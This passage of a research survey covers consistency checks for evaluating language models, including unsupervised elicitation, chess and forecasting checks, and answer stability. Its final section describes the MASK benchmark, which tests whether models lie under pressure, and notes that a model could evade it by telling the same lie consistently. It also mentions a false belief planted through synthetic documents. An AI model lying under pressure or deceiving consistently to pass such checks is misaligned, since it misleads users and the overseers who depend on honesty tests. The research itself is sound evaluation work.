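In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods worked nearly as well. One method labels some examples, shows them to the model as a guide for labelling more, and removes contradictions after each round. Training models this way closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Even a few examples with random labels closed more than half of the gap on these tests, apparently because they showed the model what the task was.

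They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA revealed some of the answers. The rule required answers to the same question to receive the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and its false answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Under the rule, the method had to label these all true or all false, so if the model recognized one as false, it got the others right without having to judge them separately. The 90.9% result on TruthfulQA therefore overstates how much of the truth the method found by itself.

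Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the original method. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a researcher without correct labels would not have known when to stop. But Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei found that the method did better than both untrained models and chatbots on moral judgments.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods on harder material. In one set of political statements, accuracy was unrelated to whether a statement leaned left or right. The researchers asked for accuracy, but nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On arithmetic problems, most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points when the prompt included a remark that someone agreed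 with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation usually lowered scores by less than five points.

Farquhar and colleagues predicted these failures, which appear here on more realistic questions. The methods also assigned nearly as much confidence to political opinions, which have no correct label, as to arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare against.

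### Chess engines and forecasters

Consistency checks are more reliable when researchers use them only to find errors. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied them to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess much better than any person. People can't grade its judgment of a difficult position, but they know that rotating a board without pawns shouldn't change who is winning.

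The chess program Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one real game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then rated Black's chance at 0% after that move. Letting it search eight times as many moves reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven.

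Leela is an excellent player, but its contradictions prove that some of its ratings are wrong. Finding no contradictions would not have proved that its ratings were right. The researchers found up to nine times as many large contradictions when they searched for them deliberately as when they sampled positions at random.

They also tested GPT-4's forecasts before anyone could know whether they were accurate. For 10.9% of events, the probabilities it gave that the event would and wouldn't happen added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. More recent models do well on simple checks. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models rarely broke rules such as the one that bitcoin can't be more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000.

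In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether consistency could also predict accuracy. They measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is about 0.01. If it gives 89% and 1%, the profit is nearly six times as large, because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty. Both pairs miss 100% by ten points.

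They compared these profits with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The table gives correlations across their forecasters. A high correlation means the less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
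| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten consistency checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The check on conditional probabilities was much more informative than the one on opposites. A forecaster that gives every event 50% passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional one, because it gives two events a 50% chance of both happening when its other answers imply 25%. The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did, so much of their correlation with accuracy may reflect that more capable models tend to do better on both. The comparison also involved few forecasters and left out those that did worse than a constant 50%.

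### Answers that survive a change of context

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, looked at single questions instead of whole models. They collected 30 answers to a question, then 30 more after putting an irrelevant sentence in front of it, and measured how much the answers changed. For example, they added "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" to an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

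They scored this measure by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 16 models, the results were:

| Questions | Same question repeated | With irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Long biographies, checked fact by fact | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Programming | 0.812 | 0.847 |
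| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Common sense, multiple choice | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics, multiple choice | 0.577 | 0.597 |

Stable answers were good evidence of correctness in arithmetic but almost no evidence of it in statistics. Simply repeating the questions gave a similar pattern, so the irrelevant sentences added relatively little. Wu and colleagues attribute the statistics result to a group of questions that the models kept getting wrong in the same way, probably because of a shared misconception.

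Agreement between a model's answers is stronger evidence that they are right when its errors are spread over many wrong answers. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and a model answers it twice, each time with an independent 50% chance of being right. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, both answers are right 25% of the time, and both are the same wrong answer 2.8% of the time. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time (25/27.8). But if every error is the same wrong answer, the two answers also agree on that error 25% of the time. Answers that agree are then right only half the time, the same as a single answer.

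The number of available answers probably also matters. The two multiple-choice tests have the lowest scores in the table, and wrong answers will agree by chance more often when there are only four or five options.

### What happens when training rewards consistency

Most of the models behind these correlations had not been trained to pass the consistency checks. In such models, right answers tend to agree because they describe the same world, while wrong answers often conflict. Training for agreement can break this link between agreement and correctness. In the example with ten possible answers, suppose the model learns to repeat its first answer, whether or not it was right. The two answers now always agree but are still right only 50% of the time, so agreement, which used to raise our confidence from 50% to 90%, no longer raises it at all.

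Models can also become more consistent on one check without improving on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, the rate of large inconsistencies fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on opposite questions, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities to remove the trader's profit. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

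Some adjustments that make forecasts consistent are certain to reduce the total error, though only a little. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% both to an event and to its opposite. The smallest change that makes these consistent is to lower both to 50%. If the event happens, the total squared error falls from 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The drop is the same if the event doesn't happen. But the error on one of the two questions rises from 0.16 to 0.25, so someone who cares about only that question may get a worse forecast.

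In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting forecasts from GPT-5.1. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. They scored accuracy only on the original questions.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Reduction in inconsistency among opposites and alternatives |
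|---|---|---|
| Average ten forecasts of the same question | −6.6% | 42% |
| Make the smallest consistent change | −2.8% | 100% |
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | 100% |
| Train a language model to reconcile them | −9.3% | 86% |

Two methods removed every inconsistency, but one of them made the forecasts worse. The most accurate method left some inconsistency. It was trained to be accurate on past events as well as consistent, and its input included the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the gain apparently came from judging which forecast had better evidence, which can't be determined from the contradiction alone.

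*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) argues that developers should train for consistency more generally, because current training mostly scores each answer separately. One of its proposals adds an adjustable penalty for inconsistency to the usual training objective. The usual objective could keep the answers tied to the evidence, but the penalty doesn't favor true answers over false ones.

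*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models so that their stated rules match their behavior. If a model states that it refuses a certain kind of request but then complies, training can remove the mismatch either by making the model refuse or by making it state a looser rule. Both results are equally consistent, but only the first would satisfy someone who wanted the model to refuse.

### Fixing a belief before testing for lies

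A test for lying needs to establish what a model believes, whether or not the belief is true. MASK, a 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, uses consistency to do this. It gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by having it write as a publicist for a company in trouble. It also includes several neutral prompts about the same fact. If the neutral answers agree, MASK treats them as the model's belief and counts a contradictory statement made under pressure as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree, MASK does not assign the model a belief, so it can't count the statement as a lie.

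MASK then measures accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the facts, so a model can be honest but wrong. The Llama model that had learned from synthetic documents the false claim that Kansas voters approved the abortion amendment would count as honest if it repeated that claim under pressure.

Using consistency as a sign of belief is easier to defend than using it as a sign of truth, because we expect a belief to stay the same when only the wording of the question changes. It still assumes that the model answers neutral prompts sincerely. If a model told the same lie in response to every neutral prompt, MASK would record the lie as its belief.
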